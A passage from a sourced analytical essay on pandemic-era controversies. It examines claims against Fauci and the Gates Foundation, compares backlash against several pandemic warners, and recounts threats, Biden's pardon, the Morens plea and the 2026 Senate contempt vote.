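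Several collections of official records became public in 2026, and Fauci's opponents have made strong claims about them. According to Rational Ground, they show that Fauci recommended scientists for American intelligence agencies to consult in 2021, while the agencies were reviewing the origin of COVID-19 for Biden. One intelligence official objected to taking such advice from a policymaker, and a colleague replied that Fauci was acting as a subject-matter expert. The objection was sound, because Fauci's institute had funded the laboratory under investigation, but recommending experts falls well short of dictating a conclusion.

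James Erdman, a CIA officer, testified in May 2026 that between 12 and 17 August 2021 the agency dropped an assessment favouring a laboratory incident. He said the records he had seen did not explain why. This gap does not prove that Fauci was responsible.

Paul released Fauci's diary as evidence that Fauci had hidden doubts about the virus's origin, according to WXXI News' *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026). But in a March 2022 entry that critics quote, Fauci wrote that the "very likely cause" was a natural jump from animals to people, according to The Western Journal's *Fauci Diary Entry Complains Trump Pushed Lab-Leak Theory 'With No Evidence'*. He was saying the same in public. The most damaging finding is that his former adviser David Morens pleaded guilty in August 2026 to conspiring to defraud the United States (Etzel, 2026, *Former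 Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*). None of these accounts identifies a virus in Wuhan that could have become SARS-CoV-2, or an NIH-funded experiment that produced it.

The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy does so with low confidence. The CIA joined them in January 2025, also with low confidence. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies leaned towards natural exposure with low confidence. These confidence levels mean the agencies consider their own evidence thin.

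Most virologists who have studied the question favour a natural origin for COVID-19. In 2025, a 27-member WHO advisory group concluded that the weight of available evidence supported a jump from animals, although the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses had to remain open while China withheld data. A 2024 study in *Cell* found that positive samples from the Wuhan market clustered around a stall that sold live animals. Supporters of the laboratory theory answer that the Chinese data are incomplete and that nobody has found an infected animal from the market, WXXI News notes. On average, 168 experts surveyed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for a 2024 report put the chance of a natural origin at 77 per cent and of a research accident at 21 per cent.

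Fauci told the House investigators that a laboratory leak was possible and not in itself a conspiracy theory, though he thought a natural origin more likely. His view matches the balance of scientific opinion. Collins was wrong to call the possibility a conspiracy theory in 2020, and doing so gave people who suspected a leak a good reason to distrust those who dismissed them.

### The Gates Foundation

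Gates never officially advised people to stay at home, but his foundation's funding gave him influence over the WHO. In 2018 and 2019 the foundation gave the WHO about $530 million, roughly a tenth of the WHO's income and more than any government except the United States. In 2020 and 2021, as American payments fell, it gave about $750 million, and only Germany gave more. The foundation earmarks most of its money for particular programmes, above all polio eradication, so it influences what the WHO works on even though it has no vote in the WHO's assembly.

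Complaints about the Gates Foundation's influence on global health are older than COVID-19. In 2008 *The New York Times* published details of a memo in which Arata Kochi, then head of the WHO's malaria programme, warned his director-general that the foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling a diversity of views. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, partly conceded the point in his annual letter for 2023, writing that it was not right for a private philanthropy to be one of the largest funders of global health bodies. He said that governments should pay more, and that the foundation would keep using its influence in the meantime.

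The Gates Foundation's funding is small compared with NIH's budget. In October 2019 the foundation and NIH each promised $100 million over four years to develop gene-based treatments for HIV and sickle cell disease. The foundation's $25 million a year was equal to less than 0.1 per cent of NIH's annual budget of about $39 billion. Fauci and Gates did work together on vaccines for years, but this amount of money could not have given either man control over the other.

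The foundation also owned shares in two companies that developed COVID-19 vaccines. It invested $52 million in the German company CureVac in 2015 and $55 million in BioNTech in September 2019, about three months before the first known cases. Accusers have treated the second date as a sign of foreknowledge. BioNTech's prospectus for its stock market launch that autumn records that the investment was for research on HIV and tuberculosis. BioNTech went on to develop a very successful COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer. But someone who had planned the pandemic would presumably not have chosen CureVac, which abandoned its vaccine after it performed poorly in trials.

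The foundation made a profit when its trust sold most of its remaining BioNTech shares in 2021 at many times the purchase price, according to quarterly filings with the American stock market regulator. The foundation says it makes such investments for charitable purposes and spends any returns on its programmes. American tax law also forbids Gates from taking the proceeds for himself, so the popular claim that he personally profited from these shares is wrong. But the foundation advised governments on vaccines while owning part of a vaccine company, and listeners deserved to know about that interest.

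In January 2019 Gates called vaccines and other global health programmes the best investment he had ever made, and said that $10 billion had produced $200 billion. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay where he set out the figures, the $200 billion is an estimate of social and economic benefits to developing countries, but social media posts later presented it as his profit.

Critics had a stronger case on patents. Oxford University first offered to license its vaccine openly, but in 2020 it gave exclusive rights to the drug company AstraZeneca. Jay Hancock (2020) of Kaiser Health News reported that it did so after the Gates Foundation urged it to find a large commercial partner. That October, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend intellectual property rules on COVID-19 products. In April 2021 Sky News asked Gates whether sharing vaccine recipes would help. He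 said no, arguing that the obstacles were the small number of suitable factories and the difficulty of making vaccines safely.

Events gave both sides some support. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, and no rival quickly produced a copy, which fits Gates's view that know-how mattered more than legal permission. But in early 2022 the South African company Afrigen made a small laboratory batch modelled on Moderna's vaccine without Moderna's help, so manufacturers in poorer countries were more capable than he had implied. In May 2021, a day after the Biden administration backed a waiver, Suzman announced that the foundation supported a narrow one. Gates made his fortune from software, which depends on intellectual property, so people had some reason to wonder whether his views on patents came from evidence or from habit. This doubt didn't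 depend on believing that he acted in secret, since he had defended his position on television.

### Does candour reduce trust?

Fauci raised his herd-immunity figure gradually because he thought people were not ready for the higher one, but experiments suggest that he could have said "between 70 and 90 per cent" from the start with little loss of trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which people saw statistics with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

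In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner reported five survey experiments on COVID-19 forecasts with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down uncertainty could raise support for policies in the short term, but a later reversal in the forecast could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also had a drawback in some versions. This resembles what happened with masks, where a confident statement in March made the change in April look worse, though survey experiments can't reproduce the effect of months of contradictory advice.

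*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), by Petersen, Bor, Jørgensen and colleagues, tested messages on more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but it strengthened trust in health authorities and weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. An official who cares only about this month's vaccination rate therefore has a reason to play down a vaccine's drawbacks, but may need the lost trust in the next emergency.

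Disclosing an interest reduces trust, sometimes more than it should. Kesselheim, Robertson, Myers and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when NIH had, even if the trial was rigorous. Disclosure can also make advisers behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their interest, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure would probably have lost Fauci and the Gates Foundation some trust at once. Its advantage is that opponents cannot later present a known interest as a secret one, as they did with the EcoHealth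 grant, although no experiment cited here tested that.

### Which distrust had a factual basis

People had good reason to trust Fauci's competence less on some questions. He was wrong about masks at first and then too confident in them, and he repeated a distancing rule without knowing its basis. Many of his colleagues made the same mistakes with the same information, so the errors are not evidence that he was unusually bad at the job.

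There was also some reason to doubt Fauci's candour. He adjusted the herd-immunity figure to suit the public mood, answered Senator Rand Paul in terms that most listeners would misunderstand, and cited a paper on the origin of the virus without mentioning his connection to it. These acts are reasons to doubt his integrity, but the available records contain no good evidence that he wanted to harm anyone or that he knew of a laboratory leak and hid it. The claims that he created the virus and that Bill Gates planned the pandemic for profit have no factual basis. A person could reasonably object to the Gates Foundation's influence at the WHO, shares in vaccine companies and position on patents without believing either claim.

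## Why some warners were attacked more than others

Gates and Fauci both gave correct warnings, but they were also famous, had influence over large sums of money, made disputed judgements and quarrelled publicly with Trump. Their cases alone are not enough to determine which of these caused the hostility. Among the people who gave much the same warning from different positions, Osterholm is the most useful comparison. He had warned earlier and in more detail than either man, but he controlled far less money and held no federal post in 2020.

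### Osterholm's alarm in early 2020

The first reports of an illness in Wuhan did not worry Osterholm much. He guessed that the cause was a coronavirus like SARS and MERS, which health workers had contained by ordinary methods, he recalled in MPR News' *Osterholm predicted a pandemic for years*. He changed his mind in January 2020, when 14 health workers in Wuhan turned out to be infected. That day, he emailed colleagues that he was certain the virus would cause the next pandemic. People he knew wrote and called to ask why he was doing something so frightening, according to a profile by the Bush Foundation, a Minnesota charity. When the United States had six documented cases, he told MinnPost (2021) that stopping the virus would be like controlling the wind.

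Osterholm's best-known forecast from these months was that the country might lose 800,000 people within 18 months. In FOX 9's *Dr. Michael Osterholm reflects on COVID-19 outbreak*, he said he gave that figure on Joe Rogan's podcast on 10 March 2020, and that many colleagues thought it inappropriate or even irresponsible. But news reports of the episode quote a different estimate, more than 480,000 deaths within three to seven months, which was much too high for that period. Bergen (2021), who interviewed him in December 2021, dated the forecast of 800,000 to April 2020. The toll had passed 790,000 by the time of the interview, but that was after 20 months rather than 18, so the forecast was good, though less exact than he remembers.

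Osterholm's critics at this stage were mostly other health professionals, who questioned his judgement and tone. He had also worked with both parties. He said in Stanford Medicine's *Michael Osterholm on Pandemic Threats, Public Trust, and the Future of Vaccines* (2026) that he had held a formal role under every president since Ronald Reagan, including as a State Department science envoy in Trump's first term.

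### His changing position on lockdowns

In March 2020 Osterholm and Olshaker argued in *The Washington Post* that a national lockdown was no cure, because nobody could say when it would end. By the summer Osterholm wanted a stricter lockdown than the country had yet tried. He and Neel Kashkari, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, proposed in *Here’s how to crush the virus until vaccines arrive* (Kashkari and Osterholm, 2020) that states order everyone except truly essential workers to stay at home for up to six weeks.

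They aimed to bring new infections down from 17 per 100,000 people a day to less than one, low enough for health departments to trace contacts and isolate cases. The spring restrictions had only brought the rate down to 6.4. They blamed this partly on loose definitions of essential work. Minnesota had classed 78 per cent of its workers as essential, while a think tank estimated 39 per cent for the whole country. Congress could support people who lost work by borrowing from Americans who still had jobs and were saving much more than usual.

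The plan depended on infections staying low after the lockdown ended. Several European countries had reached such low rates by the summer but still had large second waves that autumn. Kashkari and Osterholm acknowledged that a lockdown could harm patients who needed routine care, but denied any trade-off between health and the economy.

The proposal attracted much more attention three months later. On 9 November the Biden-Harris Transition (2020) named a COVID-19 advisory board that included Osterholm. He said he hoped to work with Trump's team too (MPR News, *Osterholm joins Biden's COVID task force, hopes to work with Trump team*, 2020). Two days later he told Yahoo Finance that if the government covered people's losses, "we could lock down for four to six weeks". The conservative site Townhall headlined its report *Biden COVID-19 Adviser: Bring On the Lockdowns*.

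Biden's communications director responded that Biden would follow his campaign plan, which relied on masks and testing. Osterholm then told Tatum and Flaherty that he had never discussed the lockdown proposal with Biden's team and that nobody would support it (*Biden adviser walks back earlier proposal calling for lockdown*, 2020). Fauci said the same day that other measures could make a lockdown unnecessary.

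Osterholm has since returned to his first position. In a 2025 Live Science interview, *We have basically destroyed what capacity we had to respond*, he recalled urging officials not to lock down and suggesting something like "snow days", when people would stay at home briefly because local hospitals were nearly full. He did not mention the August 2020 article in his answer. At Stanford he said a lockdown will never work in a pandemic that lasts three or four years. These views are partly compatible, because the August plan was for a single short lockdown with a numerical target. Still, the change is at least as large as Fauci's on masks. A congressional committee questioned Fauci for two days, but none has questioned Osterholm at such length about his change.

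### The surge that mostly did not come

At the end of January 2021, American cases were falling fast. Axios' *Infectious-disease expert* (2021) reported that Osterholm said he could see a hurricane offshore, "category five or higher". He meant B.1.1.7, later named Alpha, a more contagious variant that had overwhelmed parts of Britain. He expected the surge within six to 14 weeks, or between mid-March and early May, according to The Washington Times (2021).

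Osterholm explained his reasoning in a PBS interview on 19 February (*Michael Osterholm*, 2021). If the United States matched England's peak, adjusted for population, it would have about 195,000 COVID-19 patients in hospital, compared with 130,000 at its January peak. He said the match might not be exact, but he called a surge inevitable. He also pointed out that he had correctly forecast more than 200,000 new cases a day by Thanksgiving and 300,000 in January.

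Other experts drew a different conclusion from the same facts. William Hanage, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Powell (2021), in *U.S. may duck a COVID surge from variant that sent Britain reeling*, that falling cases and rising vaccination might spare the country a surge. Planetizen's *Experts* (2021) noted that a New York Magazine article called Osterholm's forecast a bet on his credibility and potentially on his health. Osterholm had put off his own second dose of vaccine in the hope that an older person would get it. He said people who had already had one dose should still get their second, but he wanted the government to consider giving first doses to as many unvaccinated people aged 65 and over as possible and delaying their second doses until the surge was ending.

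The variant did become dominant, but Zimmer and Mandavilli (2021) described Michigan as one of the few states with the predicted surge. Nationally, new cases peaked in April at about 70,000 a day, less than a third of the January peak. Osterholm said he had assumed the surge would spread from Michigan and Minnesota to the whole country. It barely reached Iowa and Ohio, according to a *New York Times* article that the conservative blog Hot Air reproduced in *More COVID mysteries* (2021). His centre's podcast acknowledged that the forecast had seemed "off the mark" to some people (CIDRAP transcript).

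Osterholm's advice on doses was easier to defend than his forecast. Vaccinating more old people sooner would have been useful even in a mild spring, and Britain was already spacing out its doses. But he had said the outcome he forecast was inevitable, and it did not happen in most of the country. That was a clearer error than any in Fauci's estimates of herd immunity. Osterholm continued to advise the public and appear in the national media.

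### The hostility he met

Osterholm often criticised official advice. In February 2021 he wanted federal agencies to recognise that the virus spread through the air and to recommend N95 masks for workers at high risk. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Michael Osterholm on the next pandemic, which he says will be worse* (2025), he called plastic screens and the six-foot rule "useless". He also thinks officials oversold the vaccines by failing to say that protection might fade within months. Many of Fauci's opponents would agree with parts of this, but Osterholm's criticism of officials did not protect him from attack.

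People were threatening him well before he joined Biden's board. On 6 August 2020, the day before the lockdown article, CIDRAP's *Stop attacking public health officials, experts plead* reported that he had passed threats to the police and that people had tried to get him fired or cut off his centre's funding. Both supporters and opponents of masks attacked him because he supported face coverings but warned that they might give a false sense of security. He told the Bush Foundation that he had never received a death threat before COVID-19 and now expected one every week. Both accounts rely on his own statements, and neither gives the total number of threats.

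Many people who were not known for warning of a pandemic were also attacked. *Nature* surveyed more than 300 scientists who had given interviews about COVID-19, and 15 per cent said they had received death threats, according to an excerpt in Hot Air's *I hope you die* (2021). In a survey of public health staff described by the University of Delaware, 25 per cent said that someone in their agency had received personal threats, as did 41 per cent in a follow-up. In Ohio, a state legislator called the health director, Amy Acton, an "unelected Globalist". Acton is Jewish, and "globalist" has a history as an antisemitic slur. She was not known for any predictions, but had signed orders that closed schools and businesses.

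### The Vaccine Integrity Project

Osterholm came into direct conflict with the government after Trump returned to office. In April 2025 CIDRAP launched the Vaccine Integrity Project, which reviews evidence on vaccines independently of the federal government, with funding from a foundation set up by Walmart heir Christy Walton. In its first large review, 24 doctors assessed pooled results from 590 studies of vaccines against COVID-19, flu and RSV, another respiratory virus. They found that the vaccines generally still protected children, pregnant women and people with weak immune systems, which contradicted Trump's health advisers, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *U-led vaccine project seeks to counter federal inaction, misinformation*.

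In September 2025 Osterholm and Olshaker published *The Big One*, about a future pandemic that spreads as easily as COVID-19 but has a far higher death rate. Its fictional outbreak begins among camels in Somalia, near where he had been certain in 2017 that MERS would strike. He criticised Trump and Kennedy by name in The Advocate's *Dr. Michael Osterholm warns of the 'next big one' amid vaccine chaos*, and called the government's withdrawal from mRNA vaccine research senseless.

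In February 2026 the American Medical Association joined the project's reviews. A health department spokesman responded that outside organisations "confuse the American people" (Becker's Hospital Review, *AMA partners with research group to review vaccine safety, effectiveness*). A lawyer for Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair, accused the system's defenders of conflicts of interest (The Defender, *‘Fox Guarding the Henhouse’*). The Vaccine Integrity Project (2026) has since begun studying how to rebuild independent federal vaccine advice and plans to report late in the year.

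Osterholm now has private money for vaccine work and an open dispute with a Trump administration, both of which he mostly lacked in 2020. The criticism published since that changed has focused more on his project than his character, and it has been much milder than the campaign against Fauci. This suggests that neither the money nor the dispute is enough by itself to provoke such a campaign, although far fewer people were paying attention to vaccine reviews in 2026 than to lockdowns in 2020.

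### Five other warners

George W. Bush was president when he warned of a pandemic in a speech at the National Institutes of Health on 1 November 2005. He asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu, most of it for vaccines and antiviral drugs, and said that if the country waited for a pandemic to appear, it would be too late to prepare. The speech circulated again in 2020, mainly among admirers. Trump criticised Bush that May, after Bush released a video calling for unity, but he complained that Bush had not spoken up for him during his impeachment.

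Luciana Borio worked on biodefence at Trump's National Security Council. In May 2018 she told a symposium at Emory University that pandemic flu was the leading threat to health security and that she feared the country was not ready. That same week her team's leader left, and the White House broke up the team. In 2020 Trump's critics cited her remarks to dispute his claim that nobody could have foreseen the pandemic. She later sat on the same transition board as Osterholm.

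The journalist Laurie Garrett had been warning of new epidemics since her book *The Coming Plague* (1994). In January 2020 she wrote in *Foreign Policy* that Trump had sabotaged the American response. Larry Brilliant, a doctor who helped eradicate smallpox in India, asked in his 2006 TED talk for a global system to detect outbreaks early. He said most of the experts he had consulted expected a pandemic within their children's or grandchildren's lifetimes, one that might kill 165 million people. He then ran Google's charitable arm, which paid for work to find dangerous viruses in animals. In March 2020 he too condemned Trump's handling of the outbreak.

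Peter Daszak of EcoHealth Alliance had warned for years that bat coronaviruses could cause a pandemic, and his organisation had funded research on them in Wuhan. In April 2020 Trump said at a briefing that he would end EcoHealth's grant, and NIH did so a week later. In February 2020 Daszak had organised a letter in *The Lancet* that condemned theories of an unnatural origin, without disclosing his work with the Wuhan institute. He received death threats. The Biden administration suspended his funding in 2024, after members of both parties had criticised him at a hearing. In January 2025 it barred him and EcoHealth from federal money for five years. The official reasons were poor supervision and late reporting, so this penalty is not simply backlash.

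### Comparing the cases

In the table, "none found" means that no published report was found of threats or a campaign against the person over the pandemic. The person may still have received abuse.

| Warner | Fame before 2020 | Wealth or funding power | Official role in the response | Open conflict with Trump | Stake in laboratories or vaccines | Backlash found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Worldwide | Very large | None, but a major funder | Yes, over the WHO | Funded vaccines and held shares in their makers | Plot theories with millions of believers |
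| Fauci | High in medicine, moderate outside it | Large, as head of a federal institute | Central | Yes, repeated | Institute funded vaccines and the Wuhan work | Death threats, plot theories, loss of Republican trust |
| Osterholm | Moderate | Small | Brief, as a transition adviser | Little in 2020, yes from 2025 | Small until 2025 | Death threats, attempts to have him fired |
| Bush | Worldwide | None in 2020 | None | Yes, but over impeachment | None found | None found |
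| Borio | Low | None | Brief, as a transition adviser | Little | Some, through work for technology investors | None found |
| Garrett | Moderate | None | None | She criticised him | None found | None found |
| Brilliant | Moderate | Some, in the past | None | He criticised him | Past funding of virus research | None found |
| Daszak | Low | Moderate, through grants | None | Yes, over his grant | Large | Death threats, plot theories, loss of funding |

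All eight people gave a warning, but only four are known to have faced serious hostility over the pandemic, so a warning alone does not seem to have been enough to provoke hostility. It was not necessary for threats either, since Acton received them without having warned of a pandemic beforehand. An earlier warning had more effect on what people were accused of than on whether they were attacked, because nobody could accuse Acton of having announced the pandemic in advance.

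Fame alone does not explain why Gates was attacked more than Bush, who was just as famous. Brilliant and Gates both used TED talks to warn of a pandemic and call for preparation, Brilliant nine years before Gates. Accusers built their theories on Gates's talk, apparently because they could present his money, vaccines and digital certificates as a motive. But Gates was also far better known than Brilliant, so fame may also have contributed.

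Borio and Osterholm both warned of a pandemic before 2020 and both joined Biden's board, so board membership alone is unlikely to explain why Osterholm was attacked more. He was constantly on television and podcasts, talking about masks and restrictions that people were already angry about, and the threats began before Biden appointed him. His visibility seems to have mattered more than his recommendations. In November 2020 he was discussing a lockdown that Fauci hoped to avoid, but the crowd in Florida wanted Fauci fired.

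Trump's attacks may explain part of the difference. He publicly turned on Fauci, Gates and Daszak's grant, but he seems to have ignored Garrett and Brilliant, even though they attacked him. This fits the evidence that people take cues from their party's leaders, since most of Trump's supporters would never have read Garrett's article. Yet Osterholm received threats in 2020 without any known attack from Trump, and Osterholm's critics included both supporters and opponents of masks.

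Of the eight people in the table, only Gates, Fauci and Daszak became the subject of conspiracy theories. They were also the only ones with each of three features: at least moderate funding power, a major stake in laboratories or vaccines, and Trump's hostility over the pandemic. If a feature were unrelated to the theories and belonged to three of the eight people at random, it would have a 1 in 56 chance of falling on exactly these three. That figure is the same for each feature, so it gives no reason to favor one as the explanation. It also assumes that whoever chose the people and defined the features did not know who had been attacked, which is not true of this table.

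The order of events suggests that either conflict with Trump or an apparent motive may be able to start a backlash, with the other making it worse. Fauci had lost much of his Republican support by September 2020, before his dispute with Rand Paul made the Wuhan grant a central charge against him, so his stake in the laboratory probably did not start the decline. Stories about Gates's vaccines and certificates, however, were already circulating before he quarrelled with Trump over the WHO.

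Eight cases are too few to show why some warners were attacked more than others. Gates and Fauci are in the table because the attacks on them were notorious, and the others because people remember their warnings. Some of the blanks in the last column are probably wrong. If each of the four people with no reported backlash had the same 15 per cent chance of a death threat as the scientists in *Nature*'s survey, there would be about a 48 per cent chance that at least one of them received one (1 − 0.85⁴). That rate may not fit a former president or a journalist, and scientists who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to answer the survey. A fairer test would be to list everyone who spoke at events such as the 2017 Georgetown forum, record their roles and interests, and only then ask what abuse they had received.

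## Threats, investigations and lost influence up to 2026

### Threats and harassment

Federal agents began guarding Fauci in the spring of 2020, after he received threats over his part in the response. That August he opened an envelope and white powder flew over his face and chest, though it turned out to be harmless. In June 2024 he told a House subcommittee that people had harassed him, his wife and their three daughters with emails, texts and letters, and that credible death threats had led to two arrests.

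Between December 2020 and July 2021, Thomas Connally of West Virginia used an encrypted email service to threaten to kill Fauci and his family. In one message he wrote of beating them to death and setting them on fire. He also threatened Francis Collins, Fauci's superior at NIH. Connally pleaded guilty in 2022, and a federal judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. In December 2021, police in Iowa stopped a California man who was driving towards Washington with a rifle and a list of targets. The list included Fauci, but also Biden, Obama and Mark Zuckerberg, so the man's anger may have had little to do with the pandemic.

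It is harder to say how common such abuse was among less famous people, because the surveys covered only those who chose to answer. Of the 321 respondents to the *Nature* survey, 15 per cent reported death threats and 22 per cent reported threats of physical or sexual violence. Science media centres in several countries passed the questionnaire to researchers on their lists, so there is no reliable response rate.

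O'Grady (2022) reported in *In the line of fire* that the journal *Science* surveyed 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19, and 510 replied, or about 5 per cent. Of those who replied, 38 per cent described at least one kind of attack, from insults to death threats. That is about 194 people, or 2 per cent of everyone contacted. The true share of researchers attacked is probably well above 2 per cent, but so few replied that the survey can't show whether it is anywhere near 38 per cent.

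In *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (*American Journal of Public Health*, 2022), Ward, Stone, Mui and colleagues combined a national survey of local health departments with news reports from March 2020 to January 2021. Of the departments that answered, 57 per cent reported harassment, with at least 1,499 cases in total. Even a large department was included in the 57 per cent if it had a single case, so the figure does not mean that most health workers were harassed. The researchers also identified 222 officials who had left their posts, about 80 of them amid reports of harassment. Some of those 80 would probably have left anyway after such a year.

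None of these surveys compared people who had warned of a pandemic before 2020 with people who had not, so they cannot show whether an earlier warning made the hostility worse.

A minority of the public approved of the hostility. In *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials*, Topazian, McGinty, Han and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same 1,086 people in November 2020 and again in the summer of 2021. The share who thought threatening officials over business closures was justified rose from 15 to 21 per cent. Very few people with this view will ever threaten anyone, but those who do may expect some sympathy.

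### The pardon and its limits

On his last day in office in January 2025, Biden pardoned Fauci for any federal offence he might have committed between 1 January 2014 and 19 January 2025. According to Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026), Biden wanted to protect him from politically motivated prosecution. Fauci thanked Biden and said he had committed no crime. The pardon covers the whole period of the EcoHealth grant and all of Fauci's testimony about it, but not state crimes or anything he did later.

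The pardon was also politically damaging, because many people assume that anyone who needs a pardon is guilty. Four days after Biden left office, Trump ended Fauci's government protection and said that former officials could not expect guards for life. Fauci then had to arrange his own security.

Fauci's opponents looked for ways around the pardon. In February 2025, 17 Republican state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders about possibly acting under state law. That July, Senator Rand Paul again asked the Justice Department to prosecute Fauci, arguing that the pardon might be invalid because Biden's staff had signed it with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature.

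Even if a court accepted that argument, it would be too late to charge Fauci over some of the accusations. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so the deadline for his disputed answer to Paul on 11 May 2021 passed in May 2026. They would still have until 2029 to charge him over his 2024 statements to the House.

### What David Morens admitted

David Morens, Fauci's former senior adviser, is the only person close to Fauci to be convicted so far, and his case concerns the handling of records. He had discussed coronavirus research on a private email account, out of reach of public records requests. A grand jury indicted him in April 2026, and on 18 August he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy "to commit offenses and to defraud the United States", as CBS News reported in *David Morens, former NIAID adviser, pleads guilty in COVID-19 records scheme*. Morens, who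 is 78, faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026). His lawyer said he had taken responsibility for his actions. A Boston attorney not involved in the case told NPR that the charges looked solid.

In *Fauci's "Murder Session"*, Hart quotes from the statement of facts that Morens signed. Hart's newsletter is hostile to Fauci, but the quotations come from court papers. The day after NIH told EcoHealth Alliance that its grant was ending, Morens asked for all replies to go to his Gmail account, and EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, agreed. Morens wrote that he needed to keep an article on the virus's origin "off of govt email". Daszak later sent Morens two bottles of wine to thank him for his "behind-the-scenes shenanigans", and Morens replied that he would now have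 to do something to deserve them.

One admission concerns Fauci, whom the court papers call "Senior NIAID Official 1". Before a video call between Daszak and Fauci in 2021, Morens wrote that people were constantly requesting their records, so it was most important that Fauci have nothing on file "that could come back to bite". This is evidence that Morens wanted to protect Fauci from embarrassment, but it does not show that Fauci asked him to or knew about it.

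House investigators had already published an April 2021 message in which Morens told contacts that he could send things to Fauci's private email address, or hand them to him at work or at home. Fauci testified in June 2024 that, to the best of his knowledge, he had never conducted official business by personal email. According to the *Hearing Wrap Up* from the Republican majority of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, Fauci had previously said that his staff had no conflicts of interest, but at the hearing he said that Morens "definitely had a conflict of interest". He also agreed that EcoHealth should receive no more public money.

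The campaign group U.S. Right to Know has since published more than 11,000 pages of Morens's records. In a May 2021 email that Hart reproduces, Morens told Daszak he had heard from internal sources that people at "very high levels" were asking Fauci to stay neutral about the virus's origin, for political reasons. The claim is secondhand and Morens named nobody, though Hart presents the email as damaging. If the claim is true, the pressure would have worked against any attempt to dismiss the laboratory theory, since Fauci leaned towards a natural origin.

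By 20 November 2026, prosecutors had charged neither Fauci nor Daszak. The judge postponed Morens's sentencing from 12 November 2026 to 3 March 2027. Hart notes that one of the prosecutors' reasons for the delay was that their office had its annual training on the original date.

### The diary and the hearing

Paul released more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's diary in the days before Fauci appeared at a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026. Fauci had saved the diary on a government server, according to ABC Money's *Anthony Fauci Contempt Vote Splits Senate Committee Eight to Seven* (2026). Paul used it in the dispute over the virus's origin, while other critics were more interested in Fauci's character. Peggy Noonan, a columnist at *The Wall Street Journal*, was among those who concluded that Fauci had been more absorbed in press cuttings and celebrity admirers than in the emergency.

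The charge of vanity affects trust in Fauci's goodwill because it suggests that he was serving himself. The diary's release also kept him in the news. In November the Brownstone Institute, founded by opponents of lockdowns, published the diary as a three-volume set. The institute's *Fauci Diaries* describes the diary as a view into the mind of "an extraordinarily despotic man".

Paul chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which had subpoenaed Fauci. In his opening statement, Fauci, then 85, accused Paul of "an unhinged obsession" with him and suggested that the hearing was meant to trick him into lying under oath. He said his lawyers had advised him to invoke the Fifth Amendment, which lets witnesses refuse to give answers that could help convict them. *Dr. Anthony Fauci could face criminal prosecution after refusing to answer questions* (Richardson, 2026)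 reports that he then declined to answer more than 100 questions. Paul had armed police officers escort Fauci's lawyer out of the room, according to Roll Call.

Paul ruled that Fauci had to answer, saying that the pardon had removed the danger of prosecution and that Fauci had given up the privilege by making an opening statement.

The first reason is strong for federal offences within the dates of the pardon, because the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Walker* (1896) that a witness who is safe from prosecution has no right to stay silent. But the court also held, in *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), that a witness in a federal proceeding may refuse to answer because of possible state charges. Fauci had reason to fear state charges, since 17 attorneys general had raised the possibility the year before. Paul's position is also hard to reconcile with his earlier doubts about the autopen,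 because Fauci would still be in danger of federal prosecution if the pardon were invalid.

Fauci's complaint about a trap is legally weaker than it may sound, because courts generally do not let people stay silent for fear that their answer will be charged as a lie. Brandenburg (2026) makes a better case for him in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department*, written for Justice Connection, an advocacy group that opposes a prosecution. He points out that the Supreme Court has repeatedly described the privilege against self-incrimination as a protection for the innocent. An honest person questioned about half a century of public service could easily contradict an earlier statement, particularly when Paul had repeatedly threatened to put Fauci "behind bars".

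Lois Lerner's case is a close precedent for the opening statement. In 2013 Lerner, a tax official, told a House committee that she had done nothing wrong and then invoked the Fifth Amendment. The House held her in contempt, but in 2015 the US attorney in Washington declined to prosecute her because he thought her general claims of innocence had not waived the privilege. A prosecutor could treat Fauci's statement differently only if it discussed the facts of the case in more detail than hers did.

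### The contempt vote

On 6 August the committee voted along party lines to hold Fauci in criminal contempt. Roll Call reported the vote as 8–5, and ABC Money as 8–7. Paul said beforehand that the vote was not about Fauci's opinions or policies. WXXI News quoted him as saying the issue was whether a witness who had benefited from a pardon could defy an order to answer "without consequence". His concern is reasonable, since a committee cannot investigate much if witnesses decide which questions they must answer.

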